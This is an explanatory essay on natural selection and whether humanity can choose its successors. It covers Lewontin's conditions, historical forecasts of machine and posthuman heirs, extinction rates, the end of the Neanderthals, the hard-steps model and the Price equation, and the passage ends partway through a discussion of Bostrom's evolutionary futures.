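# Natural Selection and the Succession of Intelligent Species: Can Humanity Choose Its Successors?

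## What would it mean for one intelligent species to succeed another?

Succession happens when one kind of intelligent being takes over the leading role from another. Humans hold that role on Earth now. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that humans and their livestock account for more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, and that the fate of many wild species depends on human decisions. Whatever took over that role would be humanity's successor, whether it descended from humans or humans built it.

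Writers have speculated about a successor to humanity since shortly after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. They usually start from biology, reasoning that most species that ever lived are extinct, that others have taken their places, and that the natural selection Darwin described continues. Some expected a later species of human, while others expected a race of machines. People can now edit genes and train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, so they may have some say in what comes next.

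### Natural selection in three conditions

The usual short statement of natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited summary there is. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
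2. Differences in fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

As long as all three conditions hold, the population will change. Here, "fitness" means the expected number of offspring or copies that a variant leaves.

Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. Suppose, for illustration, that one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, and that they start in equal numbers. After an hour the first has multiplied eightfold and the second fourfold. After ten hours the faster strain outnumbers the slower by 1,024 to one and makes up 99.9% of the cells in the flask. No cell has starved or fought another, and the slower strain is itself about a million times more numerous than when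 it started. Scarcity speeds up selection in many real cases, but selection requires only heredity and differences in reproduction. If each daughter cell's division time were random and unrelated to its parent's, fast cells would still leave more descendants, but those descendants would be no faster on average than other cells, so fast dividers would never take over the flask.

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't depend on what the individuals are made of. For heredity, he required only a correlation between parent and offspring, which he allowed could come from culture as well as genes. He also described test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed bare RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, with a copying enzyme and the building blocks for new copies. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes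 to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. So nonliving molecules can undergo selection, and the same mutant can have a large advantage in one environment and none in another.

The conditions for natural selection don't include moral worth either. A variant that leaves more copies becomes more common, whether it is kind, cruel or mindless. The phrase "survival of the fittest" tends to hide this. In *Evolution and Ethics* (1894), the Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley complained that "fittest" suggests "best", and he argued that the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist does.

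### Four forecasts of a successor

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, and signed it "Cellarius". Butler asked what sort of creature would be "man's next successor in the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were already building it. He claimed that human use selects among machines as natural selection selects among plants and animals. In the long run, people would be to machines what dogs and horses are to people, and the machines would probably treat them well because they would need people to build and repair them. The letter then calls for the destruction of every machine, and it is hard to tell how much of it Butler meant seriously. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use his conjecture that machines would treat people well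 as the starting point for a mathematical model, on the grounds that AI systems increasingly meet the conditions for natural selection.

The British physicist J. D. Bernal thought humanity's successors would be surgically altered humans. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), he imagined people living an ordinary life of sixty to 120 years, then having surgery that turned them into brains in rigid cylinders, wired to artificial senses and limbs. He claimed that the unaltered human is "an evolutionary dead end" and gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening.

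*Last and First Men* (Stapledon, 1930) follows a long series of human species and is narrated by a member of the last. Stapledon called it an essay in myth and said it was not a prophecy. His main claim about succession is that it has no steady course. The Second Men, who follow our own species, alternate between prosperity and collapse for nearly a quarter of a million years, set back by ice, plague and a religious war, before they reach their height. A Martian invasion then interrupts their plan to remake human nature.

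Nearly sixty years later, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) forecast in *Mind Children* that machines would equal humans within forty years, by 2028. People already keep much of what they know outside their genes, in libraries and computers. Moravec reasoned that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture could continue without human bodies, a prospect he welcomed.

### The idea of a climb

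Butler and Bernal, and to some extent Moravec, pictured evolution as a climb towards intelligence. Butler wrote that the vegetable kingdom developed from the mineral, the animal came after the vegetable, and now the mechanical had arrived. This sequence makes the machine seem an almost inevitable next step. Bernal wrote that mechanical man would stand in the "true tradition" of further evolution, which makes sense only if evolution has a direction from which a species can stray. Moravec compared the coming change to the step from lifeless chemistry to life, but he also described Darwinian evolution as blind to the future, and the two ideas fit poorly together. Stapledon is a partial exception because he rejected steady progress towards Utopia, though his narrator still ranks minds as lower and higher and promises that most of the ascent lies ahead.

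Modern evolutionary theory rejects the idea that selection drives life towards ever greater perfection, but Boudry and Friederich judge that many early forecasts about machines, and some recent ones, rested on it. Intelligence is not among Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. A more capable brain becomes common where animals that have it leave more offspring than their neighbours, and rare where it requires more extra food than it helps them obtain.

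The assumption that evolution means progress was challenged almost as soon as it appeared. Huxley argued that if the northern hemisphere cooled, survival of the fittest might produce humbler and humbler plants, until little remained but lichens, diatoms (single-celled algae) and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. According to Philosophy Now's *Nature Red in Tooth and Claw*, he thought one strength of Darwin's theory was that it also explained why many organisms do not progress and some become simpler. Even Bernal conceded part of this when he remarked that more fish remain in the sea than ever came out of it.

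The idea of evolution as a ladder still has appeal outside biology. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, an essay hostile to the idea, attributes to Google co-founder Larry Page the view that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. It also quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber on a scheme that leads the universe from lower to higher complexity. Schmidhuber's remark is about the universe as a whole, so the theory of natural selection neither supports nor refutes it.

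Rejecting the idea of a cosmic trend toward better beings does not make machine successors unlikely, since people may build them for commercial or military reasons. But a forecaster who rejects that idea can no longer assume that whatever comes later will be better.

### Five events that share a name

The same writers described events that have little in common as succession. Five of them seem worth separating, because natural selection explains some of them but very little about the others.

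Humans might die out and leave no heir, which would be more a vacancy than a succession. Truthdig similarly distinguishes a species that simply disappears from one that disappears because posthuman beings replace it. Such an extinction need not involve natural selection. If an asteroid kills every member of a species, no variant gains on any other. But selection can contribute indirectly, by fitting a species so closely to one set of conditions that it cannot survive when they change.

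Gradual change into a descendant species is quite different, since it doesn't require anyone to die early. Each generation resembles its parents, but after enough generations the population differs so much from its ancestors that a biologist would call it a different species. Bernal expected life in space to cause such changes in humans, even without surgery. Natural selection applies directly to this kind of succession because its three conditions hold in one lineage for a very long time, though chance also contributes.

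One species can also succeed another by displacing it in competition. The flask of bacteria models this if the broth runs short, because the slower strain may then dwindle to nothing instead of continuing to grow alongside the faster one. Bernal considered this outcome for ordinary humans living beside mechanised ones. He wrote that there might not be room for both, and that the "old mechanism of extinction" would come into play unless the altered people left for space and kept the Earth as a kind of human zoo. Natural selection explains displacement well if we treat the two kinds as variants competing with each other. Lewontin held that the three conditions for natural selection could apply to whole species in this way. He also complained that direct evidence of selection at levels other than the individual was almost entirely missing, and that biologists accepted the idea anyway.

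A species can also disappear by absorption, when it interbreeds with another until no separate population is left. Stapledon describes a small-scale case among his Second Men, whose brains outgrow their skulls. The species is close to extinction when a variety with roomier skulls and stronger hearts appears in North America and interbreeds freely with the older type, producing a healthy population. Stapledon credits this partly to the new character's genetic dominance, which is not quite right. Dominance makes a trait show in mixed offspring but does not by itself make the trait more common, though better health could. In absorption, mating and relative numbers determine how the populations mix, so a small population can disappear into a large one even if neither has any advantage. Selection then affects which inherited traits from each side persist.

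The last kind of succession is the deliberate design of an heir. Stapledon's Fourth Men are enormous artificial brains who conclude that they will never reach full knowledge themselves, and so set out to make beings who can. They spend centuries specifying these beings' bones, digestion, lifespan of at least three thousand years, and temperament, which should be capable of every emotion without being ruled by any. Natural selection does not explain where such an heir comes from, because agents with foresight chose its traits before it existed. Dog breeding is an intermediate case, since people choose among variants that they did not design. Boudry and Friederich argue that the difference is one of degree, and that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents. A designed heir can still displace its makers. The Fourth Men fail to understand the Fifth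 Men and try to tyrannise over them, and the Fifth Men wipe them out in the war that follows.

### The argument in premises

The case for choosing humanity's successors draws on several of these ideas at once. Set out in order, it runs:

1. Natural selection ends most species.
2. Humans are not exempt.
3. Leaving the next step to selection is a gamble.
4. Humans can now choose instead.

The conclusion is that humans should choose their successor, and that it should be benevolent, which means caring about the welfare of others, including the humans it succeeds.

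The first premise is imprecise. Extinction is common, but a species can go extinct without natural selection producing a replacement, so the number of extinct species does not show how often one species has succeeded another. The second premise generalizes from other species to humans, who differ in at least one relevant way. As far as anyone knows, no earlier species could foresee its own extinction and try to prevent it. Whether that foresight helps much is an open question.

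The third premise combines a factual claim with a value judgement. The factual claim is that selection favours the variants that leave the most copies, so it guarantees nothing about their character. The value judgement is that a successor's character matters enough to make the risk unacceptable. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that choosing would turn out better than gambling. This assumption may be wrong, since a choice made in ignorance, or by the wrong people, is also a gamble. Humans might also prefer to have no successor for as long as they can manage it.

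The fourth premise dates back to at least 1929, when Bernal wrote that people were beginning, for the first time, to see the future as a function of their own action. Moravec borrowed Richard Dawkins's image of natural selection as a blind watchmaker and added that humans now have partial sight, enough to guide the watchmaker's hand if they wish. Both passages leave the word "can" vague. It might mean that engineers or geneticists can produce a being with a chosen character. It might mean that they could also tell whether they had succeeded, which is harder if the being is cleverer than they are. Or it might mean that billions of people, in competing states and companies, could agree on a choice and keep to it for longer than a few decades.

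## How often do species die out, and what happened to the other human species?

The argument for choosing humanity's successors begins with the premise that natural selection ends most species. Most species have certainly died out, but it is much less clear that natural selection was the cause. Darwin thought it usually was, but many palaeontologists since then have doubted it. The answer affects how well the fate of other species can predict humanity's.

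### Where the 99% figure comes from

By the usual estimate, over 99% of all the species that have ever lived are extinct. Nobody has counted them, because very few left fossils. In *Extinction*, the palaeontologist David Raup estimated that 5 to 50 billion species have ever lived and that 5 to 50 million are alive today, or about one in a thousand. Even his lowest figure for all species and his highest for living ones would leave only one in a hundred alive. When he wrote, palaeontologists had described about 250,000 fossil species, or at most one in every 20,000 that have lived.

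A rough calculation gives much the same answer. If the number of species alive at any one time had stayed constant for 600 million years, and each species had lasted four million years on average, species would have turned over 150 times. Today's species would then make up about 0.7% of all those that had lived in that period. If species had lasted ten million years on average, 98% of them would still be extinct. Assuming a constant number of species is crude, but the result mainly reflects how short-lived species are compared with the history of life. The calculation doesn't show what killed them, or that life is dwindling, since slightly more species have appeared than have disappeared.

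Species last much longer in some groups of organisms than in others. The ecologist Robert May (2012), in *Q&A*, listed estimates of about one million years for mammals, five to ten million for marine invertebrates, and 13 million for dinoflagellates, a group of mostly single-celled plankton. Fossils rarely include the first or last members of a species, so they make its lifespan look too short. Raup (1995), in *The Role of Extinction in Evolution*, reported that half of the 336 valid dinosaur species are each known from a single specimen. But rare, local, short-lived species seldom leave fossils, so the record over-represents successful species and inflates the average. Raup thought this second bias was stronger and that the true averages are lower than the published ones.

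Some "extinct" species also have living descendants. When a lineage changes so much that palaeontologists give its later members a new name, the earlier species counts as extinct even though the lineage continues. Raup called this pseudo-extinction. May's example is the series of named species that runs from *Eohippus*, a small early horse, to the horses of today. *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates* distinguishes four outcomes. A species may produce a new species and continue alongside it, split into two new species, change into a single new one, or die out without descendants. The original species counts as extinct in all but the first case.

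Nobody knows how much of the 99% is pseudo-extinction, but it can't be all of it. The ammonites, swimming molluscs that lived alongside the dinosaurs, had thousands of species at their peak and left no descendants, so at least that many separate lineages ended. Still, a palaeontologist of the far future would record *Homo sapiens* as extinct whether an asteroid had killed everyone or our descendants had changed enough to need a new name.

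### Bad genes or bad luck

Darwin thought newer species usually drove older ones extinct by outcompeting them. He expected that the animals of the Eocene, an epoch that ended about 34 million years ago, would lose in competition with living ones. If he was right, the premise that natural selection ends most species is close to the truth.

Extinction is not itself natural selection, since a volcano can kill a whole species without favouring any variant over another. Raup noted that purists restrict natural selection to changes within a breeding population, so they never count the loss of a whole species as natural selection, even when a rival causes it. On a looser definition, whole species can be the variants, and extinction could be part of natural selection if species with some heritable trait die out less often than species without it.

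Raup asked whether species die out because of "bad genes or bad luck". In *Extinction*, a more technical paper than his later article of the same title, Raup (1981) tested the extreme view that extinction is entirely a matter of luck. He gave every species the same constant chance of splitting in two and the same constant chance of dying out. Under these assumptions, groups of species can vanish by accident, much as a surname vanishes when its bearers happen to have no sons. Could the trilobites have died out this way? These armoured sea animals make up about three quarters of the fossil species described from the Cambrian period, and they were extinct 350 million years after it began.

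Raup calculated that if species last 11.1 million years on average, the descendants of any one trilobite species had about a 97% chance of dying out within 350 million years. But he estimated that some 6,000 trilobite species had lived at once, and the chance of all 6,000 lines dying out is about 1 in 10^80. So random extinction at the average rate almost certainly did not end the trilobites, unless the estimates of their numbers or durations are badly wrong. Their extinction could be explained if trilobite species lasted 14 to 28% less time than other marine invertebrates. Raup also tested whether occasional catastrophes that killed species at random could explain it, and they could not.

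The evidence for bad genes is also weak. Raup reported in 1995 that about 10% of animal groups have extinction rates that differ from the average by a margin that chance alone would produce in 5%. Dinosaurs are an exception. One survey of western North America covered 117 genera (groups of related species) of mammals, reptiles, amphibians and fish from the end of the Cretaceous period. Fifty of them died out, including all 22 genera of dinosaurs. This suggests that dinosaurs shared some weakness in that disaster, but not that mammals were outcompeting them, since the two groups had lived side by side for about 140 million years.

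The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued in 1944 that in most successions in the fossil record, one group died out, its place stayed empty, and another group spread into it only later. The ichthyosaurs, marine reptiles shaped like dolphins, disappeared millions of years before whales replaced them.

Selection among species is easier to detect between mass extinctions. Marine mollusc species whose larvae drift in the plankton tend to last longer than those that develop directly from the egg, probably because drifting spreads a species over a wider area, so a local disaster can't kill all of it. In severe mass extinctions, a wide range no longer protects a species. The five largest mass extinctions each killed 75 to 95% of species, but together they account for only about 4% of all extinctions in the past 600 million years.

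Raup's explanation was that widespread species die from stresses too rare for natural selection to have prepared them. Where forests burn often, the remaining trees are those that can survive fire. But selection can't prepare a species for a stress it meets once in ten million years, however well the species copes with ordinary life. If Raup was right, many successful species died because selection had never had the chance to adapt them to such stresses, rather than because selection eliminated them.

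### Do old species die more easily than young ones?

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that a species' risk of extinction does not depend on how long it has lasted. He called this the law of constant extinction. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* describes how he tested it by plotting the proportion of a group still surviving at each age on a logarithmic scale. A constant risk gives a straight line, which is roughly what he found. The curve would steepen with age if older lineages were more likely to die out, and flatten if younger ones were.

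This is surprising if evolution makes species steadily better adapted. Van Valen's explanation, which *Running with the Red Queen* describes, was that other species evolve too. When one species improves, the species it interacts with evolve counter-improvements, so all of them keep changing and none becomes safer. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place.

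The law seems to be an approximation at best. *Origins of Biodiversity* reviewed the dispute and found evidence that extinction risk rises with age in some cases and falls in others. According to *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic*, age did not affect insects' extinction risk in calm periods, but older lineages were more likely to die out during the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago.

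Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, studied the opposite pattern. Among fossil marine genera, older ones survive extinction events better. Either genera become tougher with age, or the weak ones die early, leaving the strong ones. In their simulation, each genus gets a random toughness score when it first appears, which never changes. At each extinction event, it also gets a new random score for luck, and the genera with the lowest combined scores die. The number that die matches the fossil record for that event.

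The simulation closely reproduced the survival rates of older and younger genera (a correlation of 0.95) with only one adjustable setting, the size of the luck factor. Letting genera become tougher over time barely improved the fit. In the best-fitting version, about 57% of the genera that died out were tough enough to survive but had bad luck.

So the answer lies somewhere between bad genes and bad luck, although "genes" is only a figure of speech here. Each event in the simulation removes more of the weak genera than of the strong, but new genera don't inherit strength from the genera they evolved from, so Lewontin's condition of heredity fails. A pattern that looks like survival of the fittest can therefore appear without natural selection among genera.

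### The odds for humans

If a species' risk of extinction is constant, its average lifespan determines its chance of dying out in any period. A mammal species with an average lifespan of a million years has about one chance in a million of dying out in any given year, and about one in 10,000 in any century. Because the risk doesn't depend on age, *Homo sapiens*, which has existed for at least 200,000 years, would still have an average of a million years left, rather than 800,000. It would have an 82% chance of lasting another 200,000 years and a 37% chance of lasting the full million.

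Humans are unusual mammals because they are numerous, widespread and able to eat almost anything. This should make them safer than most, though large bodies and slow breeding are sometimes associated with higher extinction risk. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) avoided the problem of comparing humans with other species by using only how long humans have survived so far.

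They reasoned as follows. If the chance of extinction each year is μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). Suppose μ were 1 in 14,000. The chance of getting through 200,000 years would then be about one in a million. Since humans did get through, the true risk is almost certainly lower than that. With μ at 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving so long is 10%, which is unlikely but hardly astonishing. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore treated this second limit as one that holds with only modest confidence. The limits get tighter if the count starts earlier:

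| Starting point | Years survived | Annual risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Annual risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These numbers are upper limits on the risk. A risk of 1 in 14,000 a year is about 0.7% a century, roughly 70 times the figure from mammal lifespans, but the two don't conflict because the true risk could be anywhere below the limit. The bottom row measures how long the genus has lasted, but several species within it died out during those two million years.

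### Only survivors can ask

An obvious objection to this method is that only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can look back and calculate its odds. If developing science takes a very long time, every species that does the calculation will have a long past, however dangerous that past was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this in several ways. In the simplest, the ability to study one's own past arrives by chance, with the same odds each year. If species typically lasted only 1,000 years and this ability typically took a million years to appear, nearly all species would die out without it. The few that acquired it would do so after about 1,000 years, because almost any species that needed longer would already be gone. Their scientists would therefore look back on a short past, so humanity's past of 200,000 years is still evidence that the risk was low. However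 slowly the ability tends to appear in this model, the one-in-a-million ceiling rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the 10% ceiling from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

The reasoning fails if science always takes 200,000 years to develop, because every scientist would then look back on exactly that much survival, whatever the risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found this implausible. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in 100 million, and they thought it would be strangely confident to insist that science was even less likely to develop early. They also cited artwork and advanced tools from Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that art and advanced tools could come early, but it is weaker evidence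 about science, which may depend on writing and large settled populations.

A better check is to look at species whose survival did not affect whether humans would exist to ask the question. Estimates for mammals run up to 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, well below the ceiling. Hominin species, meaning humans and their extinct relatives, lasted a median of about 970,000 years after correction for gaps in the fossil record. The largest volcanic eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago. People in South Africa lived through it, and most of the great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. If humans had survived only by rare luck, we would expect to see more extinctions and population crashes among other species.

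The ceilings in the table do not apply to dangers that people have created. A record of 200,000 years can put a ceiling on a risk only if the risk existed throughout and has not grown since, which rules out nuclear and biological weapons. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If just one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everybody, the risk in that year alone was more than four times the highest ceiling in the table. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only a supposition, but natural risks could be larger only if it were more than four times too high. Technology can also worsen natural dangers, for instance when air travel spreads a disease that would once have stayed local.

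*Extinction of the human species* notes, somewhat reassuringly, that to cause human extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. But we cannot use the background extinction rate to estimate how likely such a catastrophe now is. Other species' extinctions are least useful for predicting the risks that are probably greatest for humans.

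### What happened to the Neanderthals

Several other human species lived before or alongside our own. *Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* more than 1.7 million, and little is known about how either ended. The Neanderthals, the best studied of these species, lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago and disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans arriving from Africa.

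The traditional explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction is competition. They occupied the same ecological niche as modern humans, who on this view had some advantage in competing for food and other resources. If so, modern humans displaced them, and natural selection explains the extinction well. The main rival explanation is environmental pressure, which could have killed off the Neanderthals even if modern humans had no advantage over them.

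Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, showed that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without having any advantage over them. If a region has room for 100 bands, and a band of either species is equally likely to fill each vacancy, the number of bands of each species will change at random. If new bands of modern humans keep arriving from Africa but no new Neanderthals arrive, modern humans can recover even after disappearing from the region, while Neanderthals cannot, so the Neanderthals will eventually die out. Kolodny and Feldman proposed their model as a null hypothesis, a baseline for testing other explanations, and found that the evidence could not rule it out over a wide range of assumptions.

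The Neanderthals may have been at risk of extinction even before modern humans arrived, because their population was already small. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) modelled three threats to any small population: inbreeding, random fluctuation in births and deaths, and Allee effects, which are problems caused by low numbers, such as difficulty finding a mate. Together these might have been enough to wipe out the Neanderthals, even if they matched modern humans in intelligence and culture.

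Raup gave the example of the heath hen, a bird once common from Maine to Virginia. By 1870, hunting had left survivors on only one island. A refuge raised their numbers from 50 in 1908 to about 2,000 in 1915. The next year, a fire, a hard winter, an influx of hawks and a poultry disease struck almost together, and the species never recovered.

Small changes can also do great damage to a population that breeds slowly. *Living on the edge* estimated that a fall of less than 1.5% in the survival of the youngest Neanderthal children would have ended the species within 2,000 years, and a fall of 0.4% within about 10,000. A 10% fall in infant survival, which a new disease might cause, would have ended the species much faster than the archaeological record suggests. The paper also judged that disease and violence could have wiped out local groups but not the whole species, because Neanderthals were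 so thinly spread.

The remaining explanation is absorption, which certainly happened to some extent. Neanderthal DNA makes up roughly 1 to 2% of the genome of most people with ancestry outside Africa. Genetic comparisons from 2024 date most of the interbreeding to between about 50,000 and 43,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* describes how Neanderthals could have disappeared without being outcompeted, as small groups from an unlimited population of modern humans repeatedly joined their communities. If newcomers supplied 1% of the gene pool in each generation, for example, the Neanderthal share would fall to half after 69 generations and to 5% after about 300, or some 7,500 years.

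If Neanderthals had disappeared mainly through dilution, the last of them should have carried a lot of modern human DNA. Geneticists who sequenced five late Neanderthals in 2018 found no sign of recent mixture. Five individuals can't settle what happened across a continent, but the result counts against dilution as the main cause. The share of Neanderthal DNA in living people is consistent with more than one explanation. If two equally fit populations had merged completely, a 2% share would mean that Neanderthals made up about one in 50 of the total, which is not far from some estimates of their relative numbers. The same 2% could also remain if a few Neanderthals mated with modern humans and nearly all the others died without descendants.

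Most of these models show only that a cause could have been enough, not that it actually operated. Several causes may well have worked together, since a small population is easier to swamp, outcompete or wipe out by chance. Kolodny and Feldman's neutral explanation depends on a steady flow of migrants out of Africa, and modern humans may have had so many migrants because of some earlier advantage in technology or social life. They could therefore have had an overall advantage even if the two species were equals wherever they met.

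The Neanderthals' extinction shows that one intelligent species can follow another within a few thousand years, without necessarily being superior. We can't estimate how often this happens from a single case, especially one between close relatives who could have children together. The risks that Neanderthals faced because their populations were small also don't apply to humans today, who number more than eight billion. A non-human successor could still outcompete us, but we probably wouldn't already be dying out when it appeared.

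### Would another intelligent species evolve?

If humans died out and left no heir, Earth might eventually produce another species capable of science. The best-known argument that it would not comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed in 1983 that humans appeared about five billion years into the Sun's expected life of ten billion. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) explains his reasoning and proposes an alternative.

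Carter asked how long intelligent observers would typically take to evolve if they had no time limit. If the answer were much less than ten billion years, humans should have appeared when the Sun was much younger. An answer close to five billion would be an odd coincidence, because evolution has no obvious connection to how the Sun burns. Carter concluded that the typical time is much longer than ten billion years. Observers would then be very rare, and any that did evolve would probably appear late, since they would have needed most of the available time.

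He blamed one or two "hard steps", essential changes so improbable that they would usually take longer than the Sun lasts. With *n* such steps, the chance of finishing them all by time *t* grows as *tⁿ*. On planets where they all happen in time, the last one happens on average *n*/(*n*+1) of the way to the deadline, which is halfway for one step and 80% for four. Later research suggests an earlier deadline, as complex life may have only another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years before Earth becomes too hot or runs short of carbon dioxide. By that estimate, humans arrived 70 to 80% of the way through, which fits a larger number of steps. Popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history.

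Mills and colleagues replied that an event can be unique without being improbable. Later examples may have died out without a trace. The ancestor of plants acquired its photosynthetic machinery by taking in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired its own in a very similar way about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years earlier, nobody would know about them. The first organism to evolve a trait may also occupy the available niche so thoroughly that nothing else can evolve it. Or it may change the environment so that the same event can't happen again, as oxygen-producing life destroyed the oxygen-free atmosphere in which life began.

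Mills and colleagues suggested that humans evolved late because the conditions they required appeared late. Earth's early surface could not support animals or people. Carter had assumed that the environment did not delay evolution in this way. Mills and colleagues offered their explanation as an alternative that researchers can test, and did not claim to have disproved his model.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for a world that has just lost its humans, because it would still have oxygen, complex cells and, in most scenarios, animals. Only the last step, the evolution of human-like intelligence, would need repeating. Carter counted this step as hard, as do all eight published lists that Mills and colleagues surveyed. If it typically takes ten billion years, the chance of a repeat in the next billion is about 10%. Mills and colleagues doubted that it is so hard. Crows and octopuses use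 tools, and wolves and monkeys can follow another animal's gaze. Humans may also be preventing a repeat by occupying the niche, in which case their extinction would reopen it.

That last idea can't explain why we know of no civilisations before ours. Humans couldn't have kept anyone out before they existed, and animals had already been around for more than half a billion years by then. Mills and colleagues must therefore assume either that conditions became suitable only recently or that earlier civilisations left no recognisable trace. They consider both possible, and note that palaeontologists have hardly looked for such traces.

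Mills and colleagues also raise the possibility that human-like intelligence evolved several times among the hominins and that our species eliminated the others. Neanderthals and modern humans had a common ancestor that lived within roughly the last 600,000 years and was already a large-brained toolmaker. Neanderthals are therefore better evidence that such a species can split in two than that one can evolve again from a distant lineage, such as crows or octopuses.

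## Does natural selection favour successors worth having?

Luck may have contributed as much to the Neanderthals' disappearance as any advantage modern humans had. But if selection alone determined which intelligent beings came next, the successors would be those that left the most copies of themselves, and they might not be happy, kind or even conscious. Whether these traits lasted would depend on how much they helped or hindered reproduction.

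### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the American theorist George Price found a general way to write this down. Take any trait that can be given a number, call it z, and ask how its average in a population changes from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the answer, which in slightly simplified notation is:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z), weighted by fitness

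Here f is an individual's fitness, f̄ is the average fitness of the population, and z′ is the average z of that individual's offspring. The first term, the selection term, is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. It is positive if individuals with above-average z tend to leave more offspring, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if the two are unrelated. The second term measures how far offspring differ from their parents, giving more weight to parents with more offspring. These differences can come from mutation, upbringing or anything else that makes copying imperfect.

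Natural selection raises the average level of a trait, such as height, a love of music or the capacity to suffer, only if individuals with more of it tend to leave more offspring. This applies to morally important traits too.

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. Members of the first spend some of their effort on things they value for their own sake, such as music, and leave 1.00 offspring each on average. Members of the second put that effort into reproduction and leave 1.05. Let z be 1 for members of the first group and 0 for members of the second, so that average z is the first group's share of the population. Average fitness is 1.025, so after one generation that share falls from 50% to 0.5 × 1.00/1.025, or 48.8%. The selection term is therefore −1.2 percentage points. The second term is zero if children always have the same z as their parents.

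A loss of 1.2 points looks harmless, but the disadvantage compounds:

| Generations | Rivals per music-lover | Music-lovers' share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 50 | 11.5 | 8% |
| 100 | 131.5 | 0.75% |

If there is room for everyone, the number of music-lovers never falls, since each one leaves a replacement. But if the population can't grow beyond 2,000, their number falls from 1,000 to about 15.

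The second term could keep the music-lovers from dying out. Suppose that 1% of the rivals' children take up music in each generation and no children go the other way. The music-lovers' share then stops falling at 21%. If more than about 4.8% of the rivals' children convert, the music-lovers take over completely, despite having fewer children. So a trait that leads people to have fewer children can survive if some people in each generation take it up anew, which seems plausible for tastes and ideals that people learn from one another.

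Even average fitness doesn't always rise. Harris shows that it can't fall when the second term is zero, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. But when harmful mutations are common, a fit type whose mutants mostly fail can lose to a less fit type whose mutants do nearly as well as their parents. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

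People probably value music and friendship partly because of natural selection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes an animal's likes and dislikes as "vicarious selectors", stand-ins for natural selection that steer the animal away from mistakes before they harm its survival or reproduction. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids poison without knowing what poison is. But its dislike of bitterness is useful only while bitter things tend to be poisonous. When the environment changes, a taste that used to raise fitness may start to lower it.

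### Bostrom's two futures

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored how evolution could lead to bad outcomes. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, named after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. This view holds that we can trust evolution to keep producing more complex and conscious beings because it has done so until now. Bostrom replied that this progress may have been luck, since only planets where intelligence arose have anyone to look back on their history, and that even a real trend can stop.

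He then described two futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent things but removes everything that makes them matter. In the first, people have become uploads, which are software copies of human minds. An upload can hire specialised modules to do its arithmetic, to put its thoughts into words and eventually to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves lose out to those that hire help, until no whole minds remain. The economy may be more sophisticated than ever, but nobody is there to benefit from it.

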